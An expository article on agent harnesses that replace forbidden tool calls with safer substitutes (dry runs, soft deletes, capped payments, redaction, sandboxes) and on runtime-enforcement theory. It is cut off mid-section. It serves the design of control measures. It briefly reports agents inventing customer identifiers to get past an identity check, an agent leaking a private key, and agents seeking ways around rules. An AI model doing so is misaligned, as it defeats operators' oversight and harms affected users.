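# Substituting Safer Actions for an AI Agent's Forbidden Tool Calls

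## Background: from the call an agent requests to the action that runs

An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to do things such as read files, query databases, send email or make payments on someone's behalf. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, usually sets rules on what it may do. When the agent requests an action that a rule forbids, the simplest response is a refusal, in which the software runs nothing and returns an error reporting that nothing ran. Another response is substitution, in which the software runs a permitted action in place of the forbidden one. For example, it might hide a record instead of erasing it, or pay a smaller sum than the agent requested. Substitution lets the work continue, but the agent and the person it works for may not know that the action that ran differs from the one requested.

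### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the tool for deleting records and the number of the record to delete. A second program, the harness, reads the call, passes it to the tool and returns the result to the model. This result, called the receipt, is how the agent learns what happened. The model reads the receipt and writes its next call, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer with no call.

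Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building agents on its Claude models, describes a short session in which a user asks the agent to fix a program's failing tests. The model first requests a test run, and the result lists three failures. Next it reads two files. In the third turn it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then tells the user in one sentence that the bug is fixed and all three tests pass. Longer jobs chain dozens of calls in the same way.

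GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes a turn as one request to the model, containing the standing instructions, the user's message and every earlier call and result. In this account, the harness only runs the model's tool calls and prompts the model again, and the model decides when to stop.

So the agent's view of the outside world is limited to what its history contains. In the session above, the model's only evidence that the tests passed was a receipt, and it based its closing sentence to the user on that receipt. If the receipt had been wrong, only a later call that happened to check would have corrected the error. Saying that an agent "believes" a record is gone is shorthand. It means that the agent's history contains a receipt reporting the deletion, and that the agent makes later calls and writes later messages as if the deletion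 had happened.

### An office agent and its rules

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its customer database, bank account, files and email. The office manager gives the agent four jobs, each of which conflicts with the operator's rules. The agent must delete the record of a former customer who wants their data erased. It must pay a supplier's invoice for 5,000 euros, which is due, and email the supplier once the money is sent. It must work out the company's total staff costs, which means reading a file that holds everyone's salary. It must also run a migration on the customer database, a script that changes the structure of the tables and rewrites the stored data to fit.

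| What the agent tries to do | Rule | What could happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer's record permanently | The agent may not permanently delete customer data | A soft delete, which hides the record but keeps it recoverable for a time |
| Transfer 5,000 euros to the supplier | No payment above 1,000 euros | A transfer of 1,000 euros |
| Read the salary file | Directors' pay may not reach the agent | A redacted copy without the directors' rows |
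| Run the migration on the live database | The agent may not change the live database's structure | A dry run, which reports the likely effect without making the change, or a run in a sandbox, an isolated copy |
| Email the supplier | No email outside the company after reading salaries | A refusal, or a question to the manager |

The harness can apply the first four rules by looking at one call. The email rule is different, because the same message to the same supplier is acceptable at nine o'clock and forbidden at ten if the agent opened the salary file in between. Software that enforces it has to remember. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run, gives a nearly identical rule as an example: deny email to an outside address once the session has touched personal data. The checker keeps a running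 context, which grows with each action:

C_n = C_{n−1} ∪ {a_n, o_n, δ_n}

Here a_n is the latest action, o_n is its output, and δ_n stands for signals that the checker derives from them, such as the sensitivity of the data read so far. The checker judges each new action together with this context, except that it denies actions the rules always forbid, such as erasing a production database, without consulting the context. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* is now developing AARM as an open specification.

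*Sapien* (2026) instead compiles the rules for a task into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks history by moving from state to state. The harness checks whether the automaton permits a proposed call and advances the automaton after an allowed call returns. In the office, opening the salary file would move the automaton to a state from which the agent cannot send outside email.

Substitution complicates any such memory, because someone must decide whether it records the call the agent wrote or the action that ran. Suppose the company also had a rule against paying an invoice twice. If the checker's record showed the supplier's invoice as paid, the rule would block payment of the remaining 4,000 euros.

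### Where a rule can step in

Every tool call passes through the harness, so the operator can add code, called a hook, that the harness runs before or after the call. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes both kinds. A hook that runs before the call receives the tool's name and arguments. It can allow the call, deny it, ask the user to decide, defer it for later, or rewrite the arguments. In one example, a hook adds a prefix to the path of every file write, so that the file lands in a sandbox directory instead of the location the agent chose. A hook that runs after the call can add a note to the result or replace the result before the model sees it.

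A hook that runs after the tool call is too late to save the customer's record or stop the payment order from reaching the bank. It can still remove the directors' rows from the salary file, where the harm comes from what the model reads. The documentation for Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has a table showing which responses work at which point. Before a tool call, an operator's code can deny the call, ask a person to confirm it, or transform it. After the call, only a transformation has any effect.

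*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a small language for writing agents' rules, adds a third moment, when the agent declares its task finished. An operator could use it to hold the agent's final report for a check, though the actions would already have run.

### Possible responses to a forbidden call

Detecting a forbidden call does not determine what should happen next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into specification (writing the rule down), verification (checking whether a plan breaks it) and enforcement (acting when it does), and describes enforcement after a violation as comparatively understudied. Existing systems nonetheless give operators much the same choices under different names.

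The most drastic response is to stop the agent. *AgentLTL* (2026) reserves this for violations of its most severe class of rule. The harness does not run the forbidden call and ends the run immediately. Stopping the office agent over the 5,000 euro payment would leave all its remaining jobs undone, including any parts that no rule forbids.

A refusal blocks a single call and lets the loop continue. The model receives an error message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. How much the model can do with the error depends on what it contains. *Sapien* returns the argument that failed, the condition it failed and the code of that condition. Strands Agents has a separate response, "guide", which cancels a call and gives the model feedback for a second attempt. *AgentLTL* also offers a weaker block that works more like a warning. If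 the model's next call is identical to the blocked one, the harness treats the repetition as a deliberate override and runs the call.

When a person must be asked about a call, the call waits for their answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the rule requires the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. Errico distinguishes asking a person from deferral, which pauses the call when the checker lacks the information to decide either way.

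Substitution is called "modify" in AARM, "transform" in the Strands documentation, and rewritten input in Anthropic's documentation. AgentSpec has a related feature, in which a rule can trigger a predefined action. Errico writes the modification as a function, f(a) → a′, which takes the action the agent requested and returns the one that will run. Sometimes a′ is the same operation with a smaller number, as with the invoice. Turning a permanent deletion into a soft delete may require a different operation.

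### Requested action, executed action and receipt

When an agent makes a tool call, the requested action is the one the call specifies, the executed action is the one that runs, and the receipt is the result that comes back. The three usually match, so they rarely need separate names. Errico draws part of this distinction by separating an action's output, which returns to the agent, from its effect, which is the change in the outside world. The model can learn about effects only through outputs.

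The customer's record shows how the three can come apart. In each row below, the agent has requested the permanent deletion of record 4471.

| Case | Executed action | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Permanent deletion | "Record 4471 deleted." |
| Refusal | None | "Error: you may not permanently delete customer data. Nothing ran." |
| Silent substitution | Soft delete | "Record 4471 deleted." |
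| Disclosed substitution | Soft delete | "You asked for permanent deletion. A soft delete ran instead. The data still exists, and permanent deletion remains to be done." |

After either a refusal or a substitution, what ran differs from what the agent requested. A refusal returns an accurate receipt that the agent can plan around, while a substitution returns what looks like success. The substitution is silent if the receipt doesn't show that a different action ran. It is disclosed if the receipt lists what the agent requested, what ran and what remains undone.

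A silent substitution can mislead an agent without anyone making a false statement. Suppose the agent requests a payment of 5,000 euros to a supplier, but the payment tool sends 1,000 euros and returns "Transfer complete". The message is true of the transfer that ran, but it omits the amount. Because it appears directly below the 5,000-euro call in the agent's history, anyone reading the two together, including the agent, would conclude that the supplier has been paid in full. In Errico's notation, the history pairs the requested action a with the output of a different action, a′.

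Some cases fall in between. In Anthropic's sandbox example, the result of the write includes the path with the added prefix, so an attentive model could notice that its file went somewhere else, but it isn't told why, or that the original location is still empty. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents a feature that lets a person review calls before they run. If the reviewer edits a call, then by default, before the result, the model is told that the call in its history is "the one you produced, not the one that executed", what ran instead, and not to repeat the original. A developer can turn this notice off with one setting, in which case the model isn't told about the edit. LangChain also lets a person answer in place of a tool, but warns developers not to use this to deny a call, because the model would take the answer as a successful result.

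Telling the agent and telling the user are separate decisions. In Anthropic's hooks, the reason for a denial goes to the model and a message for the user goes in a separate field, so either can be informed without the other. Auditors may also have what Errico calls a receipt, a signed record of the action, the decision and the outcome, kept for later investigation. That record can be complete even when the agent and the office manager both wrongly think the invoice is paid.

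### Four views

There are four main views on what the harness should do with the office agent's forbidden calls. The first is that it should replace them with safer actions, because a safe approximation keeps the work moving where a refusal would stop it. The second is that it should run a call exactly as written or refuse it, so that a receipt reporting success always means the requested action ran. The third is that it should return the reason for a refusal and have the agent write the safer call itself, so that the requested and executed actions match again. The fourth is that the safer action should be built into the tool, so that the office agent's delete tool performs only soft deletes and its description says so. The disagreement is largely about facts: how far a false belief about one action spreads into later steps, what the user hears, and how often the replacement is itself wrong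 or never takes effect. Another question is whether to tell the agent about a substitution, since an agent that knows can report it honestly but can also look for a way around the rule.

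## Five safer substitutes and what each leaves undone

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can substitute by setting either `updatedInput`, which rewrites the arguments before the tool runs, or `updatedToolOutput`, which replaces the result afterwards. Of the five substitutes, only redaction can use `updatedToolOutput`, because the others have to change what the tool does.

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the `updatedInput` field replaces the whole set of arguments, so a hook that lowers a payment must also copy over the recipient and the invoice number. Claude Code then applies its permission rules to the new arguments instead of the ones the model wrote. The tool stays the same, so a hook can turn a permanent deletion into a soft delete only if the delete tool has an argument for it, or if the tool accepts free text, as a command line does, so that the hook can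 rewrite the entire command.

By default, the receipt is whatever the tool returns for the rewritten call. A hook can disclose the change by attaching a note to the receipt through another field, `additionalContext`. The reason field carries the explanation for a denial to the model, but when a hook allows a call, the reason goes only to a debug log, so the model won't see an explanation of the rewrite placed there.

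### Dry run

Suppose the office's migration splits each customer's name into two new columns, first name and surname, and puts all phone numbers into one format. The hook adds a single argument:

```
Requested:  run_migration(database="customers", script="tidy_contacts")
Executed:   run_migration(database="customers", script="tidy_contacts", dry_run=true)
```

In a dry run, the tool works out which rows the migration would change and returns a report without saving anything. Depending on the tool, that report might be "Dry run: 8,200 rows would change" or just "8,200 rows processed". If the agent takes the second to mean that the migration is finished, its next query for a surname fails because there is no surname column. A search for a phone number in the new format causes more trouble because it returns no matches instead of an error.

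Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, has a dry run that closely imitates a real change. To change what is running, someone sends a request to a central server. The server checks the sender's permission and passes the request through admission controllers, plug-ins that can alter or reject it. It also fills in missing values, validates the result and then stores it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, adding `dryRun=All` to the request makes the server run every stage except storage and return the normal status code and the object it would have stored.

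Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for dry run, specifies that the storage layer should not save the object "but return success", and that the response should be as close as possible to a real one. That suits a person who asked for a dry run and knows that nothing changed. But if a hook added the dry-run parameter, the agent reads almost the same reply as after a real change.

The differences are in values the server generates, such as an object's unique ID or network address. These will probably not match the values in a real run, so an agent that copies an ID from a dry run into its next call may be referring to an object that never existed. The agent also cannot chain dry runs. If it creates an object in one dry run and updates it in another, the second returns a "NotFound" error because the server kept nothing from the first.

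Kubernetes also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so any agent allowed to do the dry run also has permission to make the change. The hook may be the only thing preventing it. The hook's author must also set the parameter correctly, because the server treats `dryRun` without a value as a normal request and makes the change.

Amazon EC2, a service that rents out virtual servers, does the opposite and answers every dry run with an error. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, a request with EC2's `DryRun` parameter only checks the caller's permissions. It returns `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the required permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` otherwise. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* lists both as client errors, which have HTTP status codes in the 400s, the range for requests that the server could not or would not carry out.

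A program that checks only whether an EC2 dry-run request succeeded will correctly conclude that no server started. An agent that doesn't recognize the error code might waste a few calls trying to fix a nonexistent fault, but it won't have a success response for a server that doesn't exist. EC2's dry run is less informative than Kubernetes's because it checks permissions, while Kubernetes works out what the change would produce.

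Software between the agent and the server can also label a dry run. Harness, which sells software release tools, offers a Kubernetes dry-run step that adds "(dry run)" or "(server dry run)" to each item in its output. The office's hook could do the same with one sentence in `additionalContext`, without changing the migration tool.

### Soft delete

For the former customer's record, the hook changes the mode of the deletion:

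```
Requested:  delete_customer(id=4471, mode="permanent")
Executed:   delete_customer(id=4471, mode="soft")
```

A soft delete marks the record as deleted or moves it to a trash folder, and an administrator can restore it until a retention period ends. A tool that offers both soft and permanent deletion may well return "Record 4471 deleted" for each, because in both cases database users can no longer see the record.

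A search wouldn't return the hidden record, so an agent that checks its work by searching would find nothing wrong. But a later step can fail if it needs something the hidden record still holds. For instance, if the database allows only one customer per email address, the former customer can't sign up again with the same address, and the agent gets a duplicate-record error for a customer its history shows as deleted.

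Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for passwords and encryption keys, has the same problem with names. Microsoft turns on soft delete by default for new vaults, and nobody can turn it off afterwards. The vault's creator chooses a retention period of 7 to 90 days (90 by default) and can't change it later. Nobody can reuse a deleted vault's name until that period ends. An agent told to delete a faulty vault and create a clean one under the same name would delete the old vault but fail to create the new one.

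A soft delete also does not free storage during the retention period. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, deleted data moves to a soft-deleted state instead of being erased, and overwriting data creates a soft-deleted snapshot of the earlier version. If an agent is deleting old files because a disk is full and it trusts its receipts, it might conclude that it has not deleted enough and start deleting files that people still need.

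Completing the deletion may take a different person. Microsoft's *Managed HSM soft-delete overview*, which covers a related service that keeps encryption keys in dedicated hardware, describes permanent deletion as two actions, deleting the key and then purging it. Purging requires a special role, so an operator could let the agent delete keys but leave purging to a member of staff. This works if that person knows a purge is waiting.

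In some cases nobody can complete the deletion early. Microsoft's Key Vault has an optional setting, purge protection, that prevents even administrators from purging a vault before the retention period ends. The only choices are then to recover the vault or wait. A customer promised immediate erasure would also have to wait, which matters if the law sets a deadline.

When the period ends, Key Vault purges the deleted item automatically. If the office's database worked the same way, after 90 days the agent's soft delete would become the permanent deletion that the rule forbids. The substitute gives the office time to reverse a mistake but doesn't prevent the loss by itself. Someone has to review the deletion before the deadline, and they have no reason to if the agent doesn't tell them it made a substitution.

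Key Vault soft-deletes for every caller, so a user can learn about this behavior from its documentation. The office's delete tool has a permanent mode, which the agent requested.

### Smaller transfer

For the supplier's invoice, the hook lowers the amount to the operator's limit and copies the other arguments unchanged:

```
Requested:  pay_invoice(supplier="Brandt", invoice="2231", amount=5000)
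Executed:   pay_invoice(supplier="Brandt", invoice="2231", amount=1000)
```

The bank moves 1,000 euros, the tool returns "Transfer complete", and the office still owes 4,000 euros. The agent will probably then mark invoice 2231 as paid in the accounts, and schedule the next invoice or tell the supplier that the money is on its way. Both steps will succeed. The accounts and the bank statement will disagree by 4,000 euros, but nobody will notice until a person compares them or the supplier complains.

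This makes the smaller transfer harder to detect than a dry run of a migration, where a query for the missing column soon fails. It is also the only one of the office's five substitutes that moves something out of the office's control, and the office can reverse it only if the supplier sends the money back. Someone still has to authorise a second payment for the remaining 4,000 euros, which is also over the agent's limit. The agent could split that into four payments of 1,000, but doing so would defeat the purpose of the limit.

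Visa introduced its Partial Authorization Service in 2005 to approve part of a payment when a prepaid or debit card doesn't hold enough money for all of it. In Visa's example, a customer wants to buy goods for $95.50 with a card that holds $75.30. The shop sends the bank that issued the card the full price and an indicator that the shop's equipment can handle a partial approval. The bank replies with response code 10, for partial approval, and returns both the approved $75.30 and the original $95.50. The till calculates the remaining $20.20, which the customer can pay another way. If the customer decides not to buy the goods, the shop reverses the approval.

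The bank's reply thus gives the till everything it needs to finish the sale, while "Transfer complete" gives the office agent neither amount. Visa also forbids the companies that connect shops to its network from setting the partial-approval indicator for a device that can't split a sale between two forms of payment. The office equivalent would be to send a reduced payment only when the agent's software can record a part-paid invoice, and otherwise to refuse.

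Visa counted more than 140 million partially approved transactions in the United States in the year to October 2016, so partial approval works on a large scale. But a shop can't apply it to cash that a customer withdraws at the till. The payment company Valitor, whose documentation describes the same response code, also requires shops to treat a partial approval of zero as a decline.

Some of the signal can disappear as the response passes through other companies' software. *Partial Approval*, Shift4's guide for developers who connect shops to its payment system, requires the shop's software to compare the approved amount with the requested amount, then collect the remaining balance as a new transaction with a new invoice number. If a developer leaves out the comparison, the software will treat a partial payment as a full one.

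Stripe's *Partial authorization* has an example even closer to the office's invoice. A business requests $100 from a card, and Stripe automatically takes $70. At the top level of the response, the status is "succeeded" and the amount is $70. The original $100 appears only in the charge details, which the response includes only if the developer asked for them. Stripe warns that a business may collect too little this way, and recommends a two-step process in which the business checks the approved amount before taking the money.

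An agent that receives the automatic response can still notice that $70 is less than it requested, because its own call is in its history. But it has to compare the two amounts, as Shift4's customers do, and the response's status gives it no reason to do so.

Claude Code makes a milder substitution of this kind. Anthropic explains that when the model requests a shell command with a time limit above the maximum, Claude Code lowers the limit to the maximum instead of rejecting the call. The change makes no difference to a command that finishes within the lower limit. If a command runs out of time, the error can include the limit that applied, so the agent learns of the change when it matters. The agent gets no such error about the 4,000 euros left unpaid.

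Kubernetes lets the sender choose what happens when a request contains a setting that the server doesn't recognise, perhaps because of a typing error. At the level called "Ignore", the server drops the setting and carries out the rest of the request without any indication that it has done so. At "Warn", the default, it does the same but adds a warning for each dropped setting. At "Strict", it rejects the whole request and lists the settings at fault. These levels correspond to silent substitution, disclosure and refusal. The standard command-line program for Kubernetes uses "Strict" unless the user chooses otherwise, which is sensible where a missing setting might change what the request does.

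### Redacted output

To work out total staff costs, the agent asks to read the salary file. The hook leaves the call alone and changes what comes back:

```
Requested:        read_file("/finance/salaries.csv")
Executed:         read_file("/finance/salaries.csv")
Tool's result:    12 rows
Agent's receipt:  10 rows
```

The tool reads all twelve rows and passes them to the harness, the hook removes the two directors' rows, and the model receives the other ten. Claude Code does this with the `updatedToolOutput` field. Anthropic warns that the field changes only what the model receives. The tool has already run, so any files it wrote or network requests it sent have already taken effect. Monitoring software also captures the original output before the hook runs, so the directors' pay could appear in the operator's logs even though the agent never received it.

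Suppose the ten employees earn 400,000 euros between them and the two directors earn 200,000. The agent adds up the rows it received and reports staff costs of 400,000 euros instead of 600,000. Its arithmetic is correct and no call fails. If the manager uses that figure to set next year's budget, the budget is 200,000 euros short.

Blanking the directors' salaries instead of removing their rows would leave a clue that data is missing, but a spreadsheet formula may count an empty cell as zero and give the same wrong total. With a note such as "Two rows removed: directors' pay", the agent can report the total and say that it excludes the directors. The note also reveals that there are two directors, which is harmless here but might not be in a file of medical or disciplinary records.

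Anthropic also warns that if a hook strips out error details the model needs, the model may "proceed on a false assumption". Its sample code could easily cause this, because it replaces a shell command's output with "[redacted]" and sets the separate channel for errors and warnings to an empty string. Suppose the office's backup command finishes successfully but warns that it skipped the customer database. A hook copied from the sample would remove the warning along with the confidential text, and the agent might then make a risky change, assuming it has a backup.

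The replacement must also have the same structure as the tool's normal output. If one of Claude Code's built-in tools returns several named fields and a hook replaces them with plain text, Claude Code ignores the replacement and gives the model the original output, which would be all twelve rows of the salary file.

A safer method is to rewrite the call so that it opens a copy of the file with the directors already removed. The full file then never enters the agent's software or its logs. The receipt may name the copy, which hints to the agent that it is reading a different file. But someone has to keep the copy up to date, or the agent will add up outdated salaries.

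Software can also hide data from a tool instead of from the model. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The settings are harmless in one version of the scenario and include a private key for an online service in the other. The researchers had seen an agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku publish such a key. They recorded sessions between a developer and an agent, then replayed them with different protections.

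A sandbox with one fixed set of rules let the key through because it could not distinguish the two versions. A second protection, which relied only on analysing the tools' code in advance, blocked the leak but also blocked every shell command once the project contained a key. The researchers' prototype combined code analysis with small sandboxes inside the tools, and could hide the settings file from the publishing command so that the rest of the project was still published. This preliminary test had three scenarios, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

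The published project in that example lacks its settings file. Publishing succeeds, so the missing file may go unnoticed until a colleague downloads the project and finds that it doesn't start. Keeping the key private is worth this small inconvenience, as long as somebody tells the colleague where to get the settings.

### Sandboxed execution

The simplest sandbox changes only where a file goes. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, includes an example hook that checks whether the tool is Write, which creates or overwrites a file. If it is, the hook puts `/sandbox` in front of the path and returns the complete arguments with the decision "allow", so the write goes ahead without prompting the user.

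```
Requested:  Write(file_path="/office/report.txt", content="...")
Executed:   Write(file_path="/sandbox/office/report.txt", content="...")
```

Of the five substitutes, this one has the most informative default result, because it includes the new path. Anthropic suggests checking that result to confirm that the redirect works. An agent that expects confirmation of a routine write may still miss the extra word in the path.

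If the agent then tries to read `/office/report.txt`, it finds either no file or an old version, because the hook doesn't redirect reads. Changes to existing files are a bigger problem. The example hook doesn't cover Edit, Claude Code's separate tool for replacing part of a file. An agent that writes a report and then corrects a sentence might send the report to the sandbox and the correction to the real folder. A shell command that writes a file would also bypass the hook. A working sandbox needs to cover every tool that can change a file.

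For the migration, the office needs a sandboxed database instead of a folder. The hook changes the database named in the call from `customers` to `customers_copy`, and the script runs in full on the copy. This is a more demanding test than a dry run because the columns really change, and the agent finds out if one badly formatted phone number makes the script fail halfway through. Later steps can use the result, as long as they run on the copy too.

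This arrangement fails when a step uses the live database. For example, the agent might update the office's booking page to show the new surname column. The page reads from the live database, which doesn't have that column, so customers see an error. The live database also keeps gaining customers that the copy lacks. When the manager approves the migration a week later, the office can't replace the live database with the copy without losing those customers. It has to run the script again on the live data, where the script may run into a problem that wasn't in the copy.

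Adam and colleagues note that running agents or their tools in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, prevents destructive effects but also confines useful ones. Their prototype confines less because it sandboxes each shell command separately instead of the whole job. The command's changes to files are temporary, and the prototype checks them against the rules when the command ends. Because each sandbox is short-lived, its copy of the files has less time to diverge from the originals.

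Network traffic needs separate handling because a file sandbox can't take back a message that has already been sent. The prototype sends a command's network requests through a local checkpoint, which allows only certain web domains. The researchers also suggest, as future work, treating all the tool calls that follow from one instruction as a single transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does. In the office, that would prevent a live booking page from depending on a migration that exists only in a copy.

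The harness's own checks also need accurate information about where an action ran. Claude Code can use a classifier, a model that reviews the agent's actions and decides whether to permit them. The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so Anthropic lets a hook send it a short note about a result. The sample note reads "This query ran against the staging database, not production", where staging means a copy for testing and production means the live system. The agent doesn't receive this note, so if a hook uses only this field, the classifier would have an accurate account of the migration but the agent would still treat the live database as changed. To inform the agent as well, the hook has to fill in `additionalContext`.

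### The five substitutes compared

| Substitute | What is preserved | What is missing | Can it be completed or undone later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run of the migration | A check of the request and a report of its likely effects | The change itself, and anything that later steps expect to find there | The office can complete it by running the real migration, although the data may have changed since. There is nothing to undo. |
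| Soft delete of the customer's record | The record disappears from ordinary use | Erasure of the data, the freed storage, and the release of names and addresses that must be unique | An authorised person can restore the record during the retention period. Purging completes the deletion, but some systems don't allow it early and some do it automatically at the end. |
| Transfer of 1,000 euros | Part of the payment | The remaining 4,000 euros, and an invoice that is truly settled | A person can authorise the rest. Undoing it depends on the supplier returning the money. |
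| Salary file without the directors | The other employees' rows | The directors' pay, and so a correct total | Someone with access can add the missing figures. The office must also correct any report that used the partial total. |
| Migration in a sandbox | A full run of the script, with real results and errors | Any change to the live database | The office can discard the copy at any time. To complete the job, it must run the script again on the live data. |

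## The case for replacing the call and letting work continue

Every substitute in the office completes only part of the job, but that is more than a refusal does. A supplier who receives 1,000 euros today is better off than one who receives nothing, and a manager with a dry-run report knows more about the migration than one with an error message. The agent can also move on to its next job instead of stopping or using its remaining turns to try workarounds.

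Supporters of substitution also argue that some rules require an action, such as logging out of the bank at the end of a job. If the agent forgets, there is no call to refuse, so the harness can enforce the rule only by adding the action itself. They also argue that a small correction gives users more of what they asked for than a refusal does. Someone who wants a customer's record removed gets most of what they want from a soft delete, which hides the record without erasing it.

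Research on blocking offers some evidence that halting wastes work. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on simulated customer-service jobs for an airline and a shop. Checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents reached their goal without a violation in fewer than 5% of runs. Rewriting the actions might not have helped much. The agents' successes were often unsafe, mainly because the models invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, and a harness without information about who the customer is can't supply the right identifier.

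Elsewhere, blocking prevents anywhere from none to most of the useful work. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, a guardrail left the share of safely completed tasks unchanged at 62.2%. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success but halted one run that had succeeded without it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, raised task success on airline jobs. A violation such as cancelling an ineligible booking already counted as a failure there, and a blocked agent could make a new plan. The agents also became more consistent. The rate at which they succeeded in all five attempts at a job, divided by their rate for a single attempt, rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

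On a different benchmark, where legitimate work can look exactly like an attack, the same kind of blocking lowered the completion rate for legitimate work by up to 76 percentage points. Substitution looks most attractive in such cases, but it would help the user only if the substitute still did what they needed, because a checker that can't distinguish legitimate calls from attacks would rewrite both.

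### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

Computer scientists studied this choice long before language-model agents existed, in research on runtime enforcement, where a monitor watches a program's actions and intervenes before one of them breaks a rule. Fred Schneider's 2000 analysis covered monitors that can respond to a forbidden action only by ending the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls such a monitor a truncation automaton and compares it with three others. A suppression automaton can end the program or skip an action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can end the program or add actions. An edit automaton can do all of these, so it can replace an action by suppressing it and inserting another.

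Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, give a compact definition. An edit automaton is a tuple ⟨Σ, Q, q₀, δ⟩, where Σ is the set of actions, Q is the set of states, q₀ is the starting state, and δ is a function:

δ : Q × Σ → Q × Σ*

The function takes the current state and the requested action, and returns the next state and a finite sequence of actions to run. If the sequence contains only the requested action, the automaton has changed nothing. If the sequence is empty (ε), the automaton has suppressed the action. Any other sequence adds to the request or replaces it.

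The office's rules need only two states: q₀ before the agent reads the salaries and q₁ afterwards. Suppose the agent looks up the supplier's invoice and then makes five forbidden calls.

| Requested action | State before | Executed action | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up invoice 2231 | q₀ | Look up invoice 2231 | q₀ |
| Permanently delete record 4471 | q₀ | Soft-delete record 4471 | q₀ |
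| Pay 5,000 euros | q₀ | Pay 1,000 euros | q₀ |
| Read the salary file | q₀ | Read the copy without the directors | q₁ |
| Email the supplier | q₁ | None (ε) | q₁ |
| Migrate the live database | q₁ | Copy the database, then migrate the copy | q₁ |

A truncation automaton would allow the invoice lookup and end the run at the deletion. A suppression automaton would let the agent keep making requests, but it would run only the lookup out of these six. The edit automaton runs six permitted actions.

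Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two conditions. Let σ be the requested sequence and E(σ) the executed sequence, and let P(σ) mean that σ obeys the rules.

- Soundness: P(E(σ)) holds for every σ.
- Transparency: if P(σ) holds, then E(σ) ≅ σ.

In other words, whatever runs must obey the rules, and the monitor must preserve the meaning of any request that already obeys them. The symbol ≅ means that two sequences are equivalent. For example, closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once. The office automaton meets both conditions. If the agent had asked for a soft delete and a payment of 800 euros, both would have run unchanged.

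Neither condition covers what the agent is told after a call is replaced. The model turns one sequence of actions into another, so it doesn't distinguish a silent substitution from a disclosed one, even though a false result can cause errors in later steps. Later researchers developed automata that also represent the results a program receives.

### Rules that require an added action

Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can edit a program's actions can enforce no more rules than one that can only halt the program, if the program may perform actions in any order and the monitor must pass on each action of a valid sequence before it considers the next. Both kinds of monitor can then enforce exactly the safety properties, which are rules whose violations no later action can repair. To see why, suppose the actions so far break a rule but a later action could repair the violation.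 The monitor has to change something now, in case the program ends here. If the later action then arrives, the monitor has already altered a sequence that turned out to be valid.

Edit automata can enforce more properties if they can delay actions. In an example by Ligatti and colleagues, a customer at a market must pay for any apples they take. The automaton can hold back an early payment until the customer takes the apples, then run both actions together. With no limit on the delay, an edit automaton can enforce any property that depends only on the sequence of actions. But it has to feign the actions it holds back, so the program carries on as if they had happened.

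Many actions are impossible to fake. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a later paper by Ligatti and colleagues that gives the example of email. A monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send it. Language-model agents have this difficulty with almost every call, because the model reads the result of one call before it writes the next. In the shop tasks that *NOMOS* used, an agent that changed the items in an order first could no longer update the delivery address. A monitor might fix this by holding back the item change until the address was updated, but it would have to give the agent an invented result in the meantime.

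*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to tool-using agents. Ray's gate can allow, block or substitute each call before an irreversible action runs, but adding substitution doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. For instance, the gate can't ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it can't reverse a payment, and blocking one also prevents the valid sequence in which a confirmation follows.

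According to Ray, substitution can still make the gate more useful, as long as each substitute is allowed given the actions already run. If the office had a daily limit of 1,000 euros and the agent had already sent 600, the substitute for a 5,000-euro payment could be at most 400 euros.

The argument about required actions still holds in a narrower case, when the monitor has some information about how runs unfold. Ligatti and colleagues show that inserting actions then lets a monitor enforce more policies. Every completed run of the office agent ends with a final answer, which passes through the harness. The harness can therefore let the agent log in to the bank, wait for the final answer, and add a logout if the agent forgot. A monitor that can only halt the agent would leave it logged in.

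Riganelli and colleagues describe a similar case on Android phones, where an app should release the phone's media player before it stops. If the app tries to stop without doing so, their automaton inserts the release first. They also found that such automata can interfere with each other. When one released the player before another had stopped playback, the stop command failed.

These insertions are clean-up steps, and nobody is likely to object to them. But refusing the forbidden payment or deletion fully enforces those rules, so the case for substituting another action depends on how useful that action is.

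### How far the executed action may stray

Soundness and transparency don't guarantee that usefulness. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried to prove that the market automaton of Ligatti and colleagues followed from the same researchers' theorem. They failed, so they built a second automaton by following the theorem's proof. The two automata produced equivalent output for valid requests but often differed on invalid ones. Suppose a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two. The original automaton issues a warning and lets the two-apple purchase through, while the second outputs nothing.

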